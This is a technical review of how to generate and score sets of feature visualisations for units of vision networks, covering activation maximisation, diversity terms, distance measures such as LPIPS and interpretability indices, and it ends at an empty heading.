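# Measuring the diversity and coherence of feature visualisations of neural network units

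## What a feature visualisation shows, and what its diversity and coherence mean

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that strongly activates one small part of a neural network for vision. Researchers make such images to find out what that part responds to. Neuroscientists did something similar in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and at certain angles. One image is rarely enough to show what a part of an artificial network responds to, so researchers often make several for the same part and look at them together. What they can conclude depends partly on the set's diversity, which is how much the images differ from each other, and its coherence, which is how far they show one recognisable thing. A person can judge both by eye for a handful of images,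 but a network has thousands of parts, so researchers need scores to inspect them all.

### Units and activation maximisation

A vision network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional layer, the same small filter is applied at every position in the image. The output at one position is a neuron's activation, and the grid of outputs from one filter is a channel. A unit is any neuron, channel or chosen direction in a layer whose response to an image can be expressed as a single number (for a channel, say, the average over its grid). *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses whole channels for most of its images. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. In recent work, directions often come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activity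 as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. *SALVE* (2025) applies the same optimisation method to features of this kind.

The recipe is activation maximisation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, trace it to work by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues in 2009. In its usual form it looks for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big( a(x) - \lambda R(x) \big)$$

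where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The search starts from random noise. At each step the algorithm computes how a small change to every pixel would alter the activation and the penalty, then moves the pixels a little in the direction that improves the total. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

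Without the penalty, this mostly fails. The survey shows an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. The network confidently classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained static. There are so many possible images that a great many excite a unit without resembling anything in the world. The gradient, the list of pixel changes that the algorithm follows, may also be part of the cause. *Feature Visualization* points to the layers that shrink the grid, since these leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but says that the effect is not fully understood.

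The simplest remedy is to penalise high-frequency detail. Total variation, for instance, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods suppress noise, but they also suppress real edges. Alternatively, the algorithm can randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that withstand these changes keep activating the unit. *Feature Visualization* used small changes, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5 per cent.

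Neither remedy does much for the layout of the whole picture, but a learned image generator helps. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, took a generator $G$ that turns a short code $y$ into a realistic image, and searched over codes instead of pixels, maximising $a(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert$. Their images have natural colours and often a single, centred object. This structure may come from the generator and not the unit, because a generator limited to plausible images will produce them for any unit. To test this, they trained networks on photographs cut into quarters and reassembled at random, on photographs with swapped colour channels, and on blurred ones. With the same generator, the visualisations came out cut up, miscoloured and blurred to match. This is fair evidence that the structure doesn't come from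 the generator alone, at least when the network under study shares the architecture of the one whose features the generator learned to invert. The images were worse for more distant architectures.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2017 recipe, when run on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, produces images with far more high-frequency energy than real photographs have. The paper's method, MACO, fixes the strength of each frequency at its average in natural images and optimises only the phase, which determines where the patterns appear. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that MACO's images still contain repetitive patterns. Its method replaces maximisation with matching the statistics of the network's activations on real images.

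Every one of these remedies trades activation for naturalness. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and the added noise from MACO, the mean activation of the target outputs rose from about 5 to 11.7, while the images moved much further from real photographs on a standard measure of distance. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the conflict as general and draw a more radical conclusion. A penalised search returns something like a single peak, they argue, whereas what one ought to know is how a unit reshapes the whole distribution of natural images. If $p(x)$ is that distribution and $s(x)$ the unit's activation, their target is

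$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

in which strongly activating images become more probable without any sharp cut-off, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. On this view the variety among a unit's images is part of what there is to learn about the unit.

### Why one image can mislead

The best-known examples come from *Feature Visualization*, which studies GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. For unit 143 of layer mixed4a, plain optimisation gives an image with a pair of eyes and downward-curving edges. Anyone who saw only that image would guess that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* then generated several images at once, with an added term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and in one the edges curved upwards, but they all showed fur. Real photographs that activate the unit supported the interpretation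 that it detects fur, and one of them showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog's coat.

A unit may respond to a whole object or only to its surface, and a single image can suggest the wrong one. A visualisation that shows only texture is sometimes correct. Many of the generator-based visualisations for dog classes showed blobs of fur instead of a dog on four legs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues took five classes with this problem, pulled out the few training photographs that showed the object whole and in a standard pose (2 per cent of the school buses, 4 per cent of the Irish terriers), made those into classes of their own and trained a new network. The visualisations for the new classes showed entire buses with wheels and windows, and terriers standing on their feet. Those for the original classes, now without these photographs, showed much the same partial images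 as before, so the blobs reflected what the units had learned.

Even with that result, some fragmentary images remain ambiguous. When the search runs directly over pixels, an image for "bell pepper" often contains pieces of pepper scattered about the frame. The 2019 survey gives two explanations, which would produce the same image. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin, or it may have been easier for the optimiser to add another patch of skin than to assemble one whole pepper.

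Other units respond to things with no evident connection. Visualisations of unit 55 in layer mixed4e showed cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that this unit does not detect some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the images contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each drawn separately. They suspect that networks pack several features into one neuron to save space, which they call superposition. As evidence, they describe a clean car detector in one layer whose output the next layer spreads over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

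### Multifaceted and polysemantic units

A multifaceted unit responds to one concept in several different appearances, while a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the "grocery store" output of a classifier as an example of a multifaceted unit, since it has to respond to rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. The glossary of *Zoom In* treats polysemantic units as a special case of multifaceted ones, but a narrower sense of "multifaceted" that excludes polysemantic units is more useful for measurement, because a score that cannot distinguish the two does not show whether a unit responds to one concept or several.

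Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on what counts as one concept. Some of the images made for the grocery-store output looked so much like fruit that the network's top classification was "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" second. Someone who knows the label sees several aspects of a shop, but someone who doesn't might well call the unit polysemantic after seeing fruit in one image and a building in the next. Units in the middle of a network have no labels to show that such images belong together.

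### Diversity and coherence

The diversity of a set of images depends on how the distance between them is measured. Moving a dog's face a few centimetres to the left changes almost every pixel, though a person would say that little has changed. Some methods force a unit's images apart, and the survey raised the open problem of how far apart they should be and on which measure of similarity. Coherence can mean that a single image shows something recognisable or that the images in a set show the same thing.

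Four hypothetical units illustrate the difference. Suppose a researcher runs activation maximisation ten times on each unit, starting each run from a new random image.

| Invented unit | The ten images | Diversity | Coherence of each image | Coherence of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | The same slanted edge each time | Low | High | High |
| Dog-face unit | Dog faces from the front, the side and above | High | High | High |
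| Cat-and-car unit | Five cat faces, five car fronts | High | High | Low |
| Noise unit | Static without any pattern | Depends on the distance | Low | Low |

Diversity and coherence do not determine each other. The dog-face unit and the cat-and-car unit both have diverse visualisations, but only the dog-face unit's are coherent. The edge detector's visualisations are also coherent, but they are not diverse. The noise unit shows that measured diversity depends on the choice of distance. Its visualisations are patches of random static that look like the same grey fuzz to a person but differ greatly pixel by pixel, so a pixel-based distance would rank the unit among the most diverse in the network.

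The edge detector's images are highly consistent and easy to describe, but they contain no object, so a score that rewards object-like images would rank it near the bottom, next to the noise unit. Real networks contain many such units. *Zoom In* describes a family of curve detectors in an early layer of GoogLeNet, each of which responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation. These detectors are among the best-understood units in any network, and *Zoom In* supports its description of them with seven separate lines of evidence.

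In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) searched for batches of images that strongly activate a unit while differing from each other as much as possible. In the early layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, they found units that respond almost equally to a pattern wherever its light and dark bands fall (its phase). Repeating ordinary optimisation from different starting points can miss this, because the runs often converge on nearly the same image. Low diversity may therefore mean either that the unit responds to only one thing or that the optimiser kept finding nearly the same image.

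### From a unit to a score

All the measures follow the same chain. A researcher picks a unit, generates a set of images for it and passes them to a judge, which may be a person, a formula over pixels or a separate network (a judge network, as opposed to the subject network whose units are under study). The judge gives a number for each image or for each pair of images, and a summary, usually a mean, turns those into one number for the unit. For $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a judge of single images that returns $c(x_i)$ and a judge of pairs that returns $d(x_i, x_j)$, the usual summaries are

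$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} c(x_i), \qquad D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

Averaging the pairwise distances can give very different units the same $D$. Suppose the ten images for the cat-and-car unit show five cats and five cars. Of the 45 pairs, 20 match a cat with a cat or a car with a car, and 25 match a cat with a car. If the judge assigns a distance of 0.2 to each same-category pair and 0.8 to each mixed pair, $D$ is about 0.53. A dog-face unit whose 45 pairs all have a distance of 0.53 gets the same score. $C$ doesn't distinguish the two units either, because every image is recognisable on its own.

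The choice of classifier used to evaluate the images can matter as much. Fel and colleagues made 500 images with MACO, each for a different class output of the same vision transformer, and tested whether six other classifiers could identify the class. EfficientNet correctly classified 88 per cent of the MACO images and 25 per cent of those made with the 2017 recipe, a gap of 63 points. With Xception, the figures were 85 and 61, a gap of 24. MACO came out ahead with all six classifiers, so the ranking looks solid, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the classifier. Because the test uses only one image per unit, it can compare methods but can't measure the diversity of any one unit's images.

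A coherence score also partly measures people's taste if they chose the image-generation settings by eye before the judge saw the images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried random settings for the penalty weight, the learning rate and the number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They also reported no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognisable it was, so they could not have chosen the settings by activation alone.

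## Generating the set of images to be measured

The diversity score of a set of images depends on the method that produced them as well as on the unit. The score falls if all runs end in the same image and rises if the method forces the images apart, though some of the added differences may have nothing to do with the unit. Two groups that used different methods have already come to opposite conclusions about the early layers of image classifiers.

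### Random restarts

The simplest method is to repeat the search from new random noise, but this gives a varied set only if the runs end at different images. Erhan and colleagues found in 2009 that the runs usually ended at the same image, as Nguyen and colleagues recount in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*.

Cadena and colleagues use two kinds of cell from the visual cortex to explain how this hides part of a unit's behaviour. A simple cell responds to a small patch of stripes at one angle and spacing, but only if the light and dark stripes fall in the right places. A complex cell responds to the same patch wherever the stripes fall. In a classic model from Hubel and Wiesel, a complex cell pools simple cells that each prefer a different position of the stripes. If the pooling is slightly uneven, one position gives the strongest response, but every other position still gives at least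 about 80 per cent of that response. The gradient leads the search to that peak. When the team optimised six images for such a model without any pressure to differ, four converged on the single best patch. A researcher who saw only these images could easily have mistaken the complex cell for a simple one.

The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists several small changes that make the runs produce more varied images. Researchers have added noise at every step, or switched off some of the network's internal paths while computing the gradient. They have also maximised two units at once. Pairing a bird unit with an apron unit, and then with a candle unit, gives two distinct pictures of birds. This variety comes from the partner units, so it shows only that the bird unit can stay active in images containing aprons or candles, not that it responds to them. The survey reports that these methods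 had limited success, and each adds settings to choose.

### Starting from averages of real photographs

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* starts activation maximisation from an average of real photographs instead of random noise. For an output unit such as "bell pepper", Nguyen and colleagues recorded the network's activity in a late layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, for each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class. They reduced each list to a point in two dimensions, with similar photographs close together, and divided the points into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest each cluster's centre, pixel by pixel, and used each average as a starting image. For the pepper unit, the resulting images showed a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, green peppers on the plant and several other scenes. Units inside the network have no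 class of their own, so for each one they clustered the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated it most.

Some of the variety in such a set may come from the starting images. The averages already contain the colours and rough layout of a scene, and the optimiser may keep them. In one test the team started from a photograph of a fish and maximised the output for "fishing reel". The search added more fish but no reels. The test can't show whether the reel unit responds to fish, because people photograph the two together, or whether the starting picture determined the outcome.

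In other runs, the result didn't reflect the starting image. Starting from a picture of a stuffed or cut-open pepper, the search produced a whole one. For one unit in a late hidden layer, a white photocopier and a truck both turned into something like a yellow dog. When starting images this different lead to the same result, low diversity is better evidence about the unit than when ten patches of noise do, but it still isn't proof. Nguyen and colleagues point out that whole peppers may be much more common in the training data, so that the search moves towards them from almost any starting image.

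The team also chose the number of clusters, setting it to ten by hand, and left open how to find the true number of appearances that a unit responds to. Ten images from this method therefore don't show that the unit has ten facets. Whether the clusters could themselves serve as a score is a separate question.

With this method, CaffeNet's units showed noticeable facets only from the third layer onwards. This suggests that each unit in the first two layers responds to one thing.

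### Adding a diversity term

The optimiser can also receive a direct reward for making images differ. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) used an early version of this for a related problem, reconstructing images from a stored list of features. Its objective penalised pairs of reconstructions that looked too similar, with similarity defined by colour, by edges or within one region of the image. The colour version gave images that varied slightly in hue, and the edge version gave images whose outlines shifted a little. The researcher thus decides in advance what sort of difference to look for. When Vondrick and colleagues compared the versions by distance in a colour space, the colour version was the most diverse, which is unsurprising because it rewards nearly the same thing.

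*Feature Visualization* applied the idea to activation maximisation with a measure borrowed from artistic style transfer. Let $h_i(p)$ be the response of channel $i$ at position $p$ in some layer. For each image, one computes the Gram matrix

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p h_i(p)\, h_j(p),$$

which records how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same places. The diversity term is then

$$C_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{m}\sum_{m' \neq m} \frac{\langle G_m, G_{m'}\rangle}{\lVert G_m\rVert\,\lVert G_{m'}\rVert},$$

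where $m$ and $m'$ run over the images in the set. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two Gram matrices, equal to 1 when they match up to scale. The optimiser maximises this term together with the unit's activation. In *Feature Visualization* it brought out four different curved patterns for a unit in layer mixed4a and several kinds of ball for one in mixed5a.

The Gram matrix sums over all positions, so it discards location. A dog's face on the left of the frame has almost the same matrix as the same face on the right, so the term does not reward moving the face. The term does reward new textures and new combinations of features. It would be of little use for the complex cell, where the images to be found are the same stripes in shifted positions.

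### Rewarding the smallest distance in a batch

Cadena and colleagues optimise a whole batch of images together and reward the distance between the two most similar ones. Starting from white noise, they maximise

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $a(x_i)$ is the unit's activation on image $x_i$, and $P(x_i)$ is the probability that PixelCNN++, a separate model of natural images, assigns to it. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.0005, which the team chose by looking at trial images. The last term is the diversity term, with weight $\lambda$.

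The distance $d$ is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two lists of activations, taken from the convolutional layer just before the unit's own:

$$d(x_i, x_j) = \lVert h(x_i) - h(x_j) \rVert_2.$$

Pixel differences that don't affect this layer therefore don't count. The aim was to reward differences that matter perceptually. One drawback is that distances are measured differently for units in different layers, so a distance of 5 in one layer needn't mean the same amount of variety as a distance of 5 in another.

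Raising $\lambda$ moves the images apart but eventually lowers the activation. The team tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and kept the largest one at which the average activation stayed above a fixed share of the maximum. The smallest distance in the batch at that setting measures how much the images can vary while still strongly activating the unit. The team chose the thresholds after inspecting the images, using 80 per cent for the model complex cell and 90 per cent for real networks. For the model complex cell, the six images spread evenly over all positions of the stripes at $\lambda = 2$, but at higher values the batch began to include images that activated the cell poorly.

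They applied this to the early and middle convolutional layers of VGG-19. For all 256 units in one of these layers, conv3_1, the diversity term at least doubled the smallest distance between images, and for some units increased it up to a hundredfold, while the average activation fell by no more than 10 per cent. A network with the same architecture but random weights showed much less of this effect. Since the diversity term was equally free to force images apart in both networks, this suggests that the units' tolerance for such variation came from training. The hundredfold increase is harder to interpret because it is relative to the smallest distance without the term. If two of the original images were nearly identical, that distance was close to zero and almost any change would multiply it many times over.

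The images showed roughly two types of unit. Some units respond to a texture, such as a dark grid on a lighter background, wherever its lines fall. Others respond to a shape in a fixed place, such as a circle in the lower half of the unit's field of view, and still respond when its colour, size or local detail changes. To test for texture, the team optimised an image twice as wide as the unit's field of view so that every crop from it would activate the unit, then compared the crops' activation with that of the six diverse images. To test for shape, they averaged the six images in pairs, giving 15 blends, and measured how strongly the blends activated the unit. Texture units responded well to the crops and poorly to the blends, and shape units did the reverse. Across a wide range of layers, units that scored high on one test tended to score low on the other. The smallest distance alone wouldn't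 separate the two types, since very different images can strongly activate either.

ResNet-50, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same task, produced different results. Its early units tolerated less variation on average, and almost none of them responded to a texture regardless of position. Tolerance to local changes of shape remained common. The distances are hard to compare between the two networks because each network's distances are measured on its own scale, but the crop test uses a ratio of activations within one network and shows the same difference. The team argues that they would have missed this difference if they had run only ordinary activation maximisation.

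These results contradict the finding that early units have no noticeable facets. The subject networks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. However, Cadena and colleagues show images of the same VGG-19 units made with and without the diversity term, and the sets made without it look far less varied. At least part of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how each group made its images.

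There is also some support from biology. The team ran the method on a small network trained to predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, and it recovered the known simple and complex cells. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes later work that used a model fitted to recordings to synthesise dissimilar images for single neurons in mice, with checks in the living animal. The images showed that some neurons tolerate shifts of a fine texture in one part of their receptive field but need a fixed coarse pattern in another.

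### Mean distance and smallest distance

The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* is a sum over all pairs of images, as is the usual score $D$, whereas the batch method uses only the closest pair. Shifting a striped pattern by one full period leaves it unchanged, so its possible positions form a circle. Suppose, for example, that six images lie on such a circle of radius 1, either with three at each of two opposite points or evenly spaced, 60 degrees apart. The clumped arrangement contains only two distinct images.

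There are 15 pairs. When the images clump, 6 pairs have distance 0 and 9 have distance 2, so the squared distances add up to 36 and average 2.4. With even spacing, 6 pairs have distance 1, 6 have distance $\sqrt{3}$ and 3 have distance 2, so the squared distances again add up to $6 + 18 + 12 = 36$.

| Measure over the 15 pairs | Three images at each of two opposite points | Six evenly spaced images |
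|---|---|---|
| Mean angle | 108° | 108° |
| Mean distance | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| Mean squared distance | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Mean fourth power of distance | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Smallest distance | 0 | 1 |

The tie in squared distance is no accident. For $n$ points on this circle,

$$\sum_{i<j} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 = n^2 - \Big\lVert \sum_i x_i \Big\rVert^2,$$

so every arrangement that balances around the centre reaches the maximum. An optimiser that maximises mean squared distance has no reason to prefer six different images to two. The smallest distance separates the arrangements at once.

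Cadena and colleagues argue more strongly for the smallest distance, claiming that the average distance is greatest, at 90 degrees, when all the images sit at two opposite phases, and that even spacing gives a smaller average for more than four images. The table doesn't support this. The two arrangements have the same average angular distance, and even spacing has the larger average Euclidean distance, which is the distance the paper's formula defines. (Including the zero distance from each image to itself gives an average angle of 90 degrees for both arrangements.) *Discrete Energy Asymptotics on a Riemannian circle* (2009) shows that, for an even number of points, any arrangement symmetric about the centre maximises the sum of angular distances, while even spacing stops being optimal for Euclidean distances only when they are raised to a power above 2. The claim is therefore wrong for angles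 and for plain and squared Euclidean distances, though it holds for fourth powers, for example.

Their advice to use the smallest distance still makes sense, because the images that excite a unit needn't lie on a circle. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) places 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The average distance between points is greatest, at 0.91, when four points share each corner. A visibly better spread averages only 0.71. Maximising the average pushes points to the edge of the space and leaves the middle empty, even when the distances aren't squared.

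The smallest distance works well as a goal for the optimiser but poorly as a score for comparing finished sets. If 15 of the 16 points are well spread and the last one duplicates a neighbour, the smallest distance is 0, lower than for 16 distinct points crowded together. Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a diversity measure: it should rise whenever any distance rises, replacing a duplicate with a new item should always raise it, and small changes in distance should change it only slightly. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three. The average distance fails the requirement on duplicates, and the smallest distance doesn't change when a larger one grows. They constructed two measures that meet all three requirements, but both are too slow to compute in practice. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) addresses all three requirements for another measure,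 but its proofs cover only distances between points in Euclidean space. Until such a measure is in common use, it seems sensible to report both the average and the smallest distance.

*Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* (Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2019) maximises a sum of squared distances and still produces varied images. It requires every image to activate the unit within a chosen range, and pushes the images apart subject to that limit. It first makes ten images, stopping as soon as all ten are inside the range, then makes each of the other 490 by taking a single step outwards from an image already made. Because the search never runs to the maximum, it may stop before the images start to clump. To test the diversity term, the paper started all the images from the same random point. The results were nearly identical without the term and clearly different with it.

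Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán's 500 images for the "volcano" output had a mean distance of 5.58, compared with 4.82 for an earlier sampling method, and two other outputs showed similar gaps. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because distance was measured in the same network layer where its objective pushes images apart, and because the earlier method didn't restrict its images to an activation range. A fairer test would use a distance that neither method optimises, such as LPIPS, a perceptual distance based on the features of a separate network.

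### Artefacts and the selection of images

A diversity term rewards any difference between images, whether or not the unit responds to it. *Feature Visualization* warns that this can make unrelated details such as eyes appear. The risk is presumably greater when the objective averages a channel over the whole image, since the optimiser can then fill one corner with something irrelevant with little effect on the average. An added eye raises measured diversity, and it may also raise coherence, because people recognise eyes easily. The images can also differ in ways that don't match natural categories. For the unit that responds to balls, ideally one image would show footballs and another tennis balls, but the term doesn't separate them so neatly. Natural exemplars help to catch both problems, because a detail that never appears in the real images that excite a unit is likely to be an artefact.

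Choosing among finished images can also distort the scores. Many researchers run several restarts and keep the image with the highest activation, which may not be the one people would find most recognisable. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) gives an example. TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts fMRI activity across the human brain from video and other inputs. Bladon and Bent optimised still images to maximise its prediction for each of seven brain regions, with five restarts per region. For a region that responds to faces, all five images contained facial features, but the one with the highest activation wasn't clearly the most face-like.

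The evidence is thin because there were only five restarts, the authors judged the images by eye, and the target was the average over a whole brain region instead of a single unit. The clearest face in their figure isn't one of the original five, because they replaced one image with the best face their method had ever produced. A second comparison in the same paper is better evidence. A greyscale image and a colour image for the face region reached almost the same activation, 0.339 and 0.343, yet fine-grained texture and odd tints overlaid the face in the colour version. This agrees with the earlier finding by Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues that activation and recognisability were uncorrelated.

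Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative images by inspection. That is reasonable for an illustration but not for a measurement, because a coherence score computed on images chosen for being recognisable will be too high. Scoring every restart, or a random selection of them, avoids this problem.

### Settings that a study must report

The studies above differ in nearly every setting that affects a diversity score.

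| Study | Images per unit | Starting point | Limit on activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2016 | 10 | Averages of 15 photographs | None |
| Cadena and colleagues | 6 | White noise | Average at least 90% of maximum |
| Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán | 500 | Random, then small steps | Every image within a fixed range |
| Bladon and Bent | 5 | Random | None |

The number of images matters because adding an image can lower the smallest distance between any two images but never raise it. On the unit circle, the smallest distance is 1 for six evenly spaced images and about 0.52 for twelve, though twelve cover the circle better. A study also needs to state how many restarts it ran and how it chose among them. The 500 images in the table come from ten starts, so they represent far fewer than 500 independent searches.

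An activation threshold can apply to each image or only to the average across the set. Five images at full activation and one at 40 per cent still average 90 per cent, and the weak one could account for much of the diversity. The level of the threshold also matters. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán studied a unit in CaffeNet that responds to faces. Their images showed mostly human faces at activations between 170 and 200, while dogs' faces with fur appeared between 260 and 300. Two studies that each reported only one of these ranges would describe the unit differently.

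The report should give the weight of each penalty and explain how the researchers chose it, including any choice made by eye. For the diversity term, it should give the distance used, the layer where it is measured, and whether the optimiser maximises the average distance or the smallest. It should also state whether the target was one neuron or a whole channel, because Cadena and colleagues found that maximising a channel can hide what a single neuron responds to. One of their units detects a circular pattern with rays in a particular place, but the image for its whole channel was a field of slanted edges with no circle.

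## Perceptual distance between a unit's images

A fair comparison between sets of images needs a distance that no method optimises, and preferably one that agrees with what people see. Pixel distance doesn't, partly because of small shifts and partly because blurring a photograph changes its look a lot but its pixel values only a little. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced the usual alternative, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so it is zero for identical images and grows as they become less alike.

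### How LPIPS compares two images

LPIPS uses a pretrained image classifier as its judge network, usually AlexNet, VGG or the much smaller SqueezeNet. Both images go through the judge, and LPIPS keeps the activations from several layers (five in AlexNet). At each position in a layer there is a list of activations, one per channel. LPIPS scales each list to length 1 and takes the difference between the two images' lists at the same position. It multiplies each channel's difference by a learned weight, squares the results and adds them up. Finally it averages over the positions in each layer and sums over the layers:

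$$d(x, y) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\lVert w_l \odot (\hat{f}^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - \hat{f}^{\,l}_{hw}(y)) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\hat{f}^{\,l}_{hw}(x)$ is the scaled list for image $x$ at position $(h, w)$ of layer $l$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The weights are $w_l$, and $\odot$ denotes channel-by-channel multiplication.

Suppose a layer has one position and two channels. Activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) both normalise to (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between them is zero even though the second response is twice as strong. Activations of (4, 3) normalise to (0.8, 0.6), which differs from (0.6, 0.8) by 0.2 in each channel. With both weights at 1, the distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the first channel's weight is zero, the distance drops to 0.04.

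LPIPS compares the two images position by position, so unlike a comparison of Gram matrices, it can give a large distance when they show the same object in different places.

### The human choices behind the weights

To fit the weights, Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, warping and compression, as well as the flawed outputs of small networks trained for tasks such as removing noise. The training set had about 151,000 such triplets with two judgements each, and people took roughly three seconds per judgement. The patches were small so that people would focus on low-level similarity rather than on what the picture showed.

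In the standard version, the judge network stays fixed during training. A small extra network takes the two LPIPS distances, one for each distorted patch, and predicts which patch people chose. Training adjusts the channel weights to improve this prediction. The weights can't go below zero, since a larger difference in some feature shouldn't reduce the distance between two images. For AlexNet, about 80 per cent of the weights in the first layer ended at exactly zero, compared with 28 per cent in the fifth, so the distance ignores much of what the first layer computes.

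Zhang and colleagues scored each distance by how often it agreed with people's choices, counting every individual judgement. People scored 73.9 per cent, because they often disagree with each other. Pixel distance scored 63.2, AlexNet's features with equal weights scored 68.9, and learning the feature weights raised that to 69.8. Most of the gain over pixels comes from the pretrained features, and very little from the learned feature weights. Training the network matters, since an untrained network with random weights scored only 64.3.

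### Mean pairwise LPIPS as a diversity score

With LPIPS as the distance measure, the score $D$ from the first section is the average LPIPS over all pairs of images in a unit's set. Averaging LPIPS over pairs comes from research on image generation. *Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation* (2017) studied systems that turn one picture into many possible others, such as a map into plausible satellite photographs. A revised version measured diversity as the average LPIPS over 1,900 pairs of outputs, drawn from 100 inputs. *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) used the same score for pairs of outputs from a single input, which is similar to comparing ten images made for a single unit.

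The first of these papers shows that artefacts can increase the measured distance between images. Pairs of real satellite photographs had an average distance of 0.262, and the paper's own system, BicycleGAN, reached 0.110. A simpler system reached 0.204, almost twice BicycleGAN's score, but much of its variety consisted of artefacts, and people mistook its outputs for real photographs only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for BicycleGAN. This problem is more likely to affect feature visualisations, because few of them look like photographs.

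0.262 was a useful ceiling because outputs for one map shouldn't vary more than satellite photographs in general. A similar reference for feature visualisations would be the average LPIPS between images made for different units with the same settings. Without this reference, a $D$ of 0.4 is hard to interpret, because LPIPS has no fixed upper limit and its scale depends on the judge network.

LPIPS is also a squared distance, so its average inherits the weakness of mean squared distance described in the previous section. If $z_i$ is the long list of all the weighted activations for image $i$, with each layer scaled for its size, LPIPS between two images is $\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2$, and the average over all pairs works out as

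$$D = \frac{2}{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z_i - \bar{z} \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average of the lists. The score depends only on how far the images lie from their common average, not on how evenly they are spread. Taking the square root of each LPIPS value before averaging gives an ordinary distance, which did separate the two arrangements in the example of six images on a circle.

### An interpretability index from a unit's top images

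Generation research treats a high average distance as good. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used nearly the same quantity in the opposite sense. If the images that most excite a unit resemble each other, they reasoned, a person can probably tell what the unit responds to. Their interpretability index for a unit $u$ is the average similarity among its top $M = 5$ images,

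$$\mathrm{II}(u) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k).$$

Klindt and colleagues use natural exemplars, the five images in a dataset that activate the unit most strongly. One sentence of their paper defines the images as synthetic, but the formula selects them from the dataset. They chose real images because in earlier experiments people had consistently understood units better from these than from feature visualisations.

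One study compared three kinds of similarity. Colour similarity uses the difference between two images' average colours. LPIPS measures similarity at a level between colour and class. Label similarity is 1 if the two images belong to the same class of the dataset and 0 otherwise. LPIPS is the easiest to apply to feature visualisations, because a synthetic image has no label and its average colour may depend more on the optimiser's settings than on the unit.

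#### Agreement with people's choices

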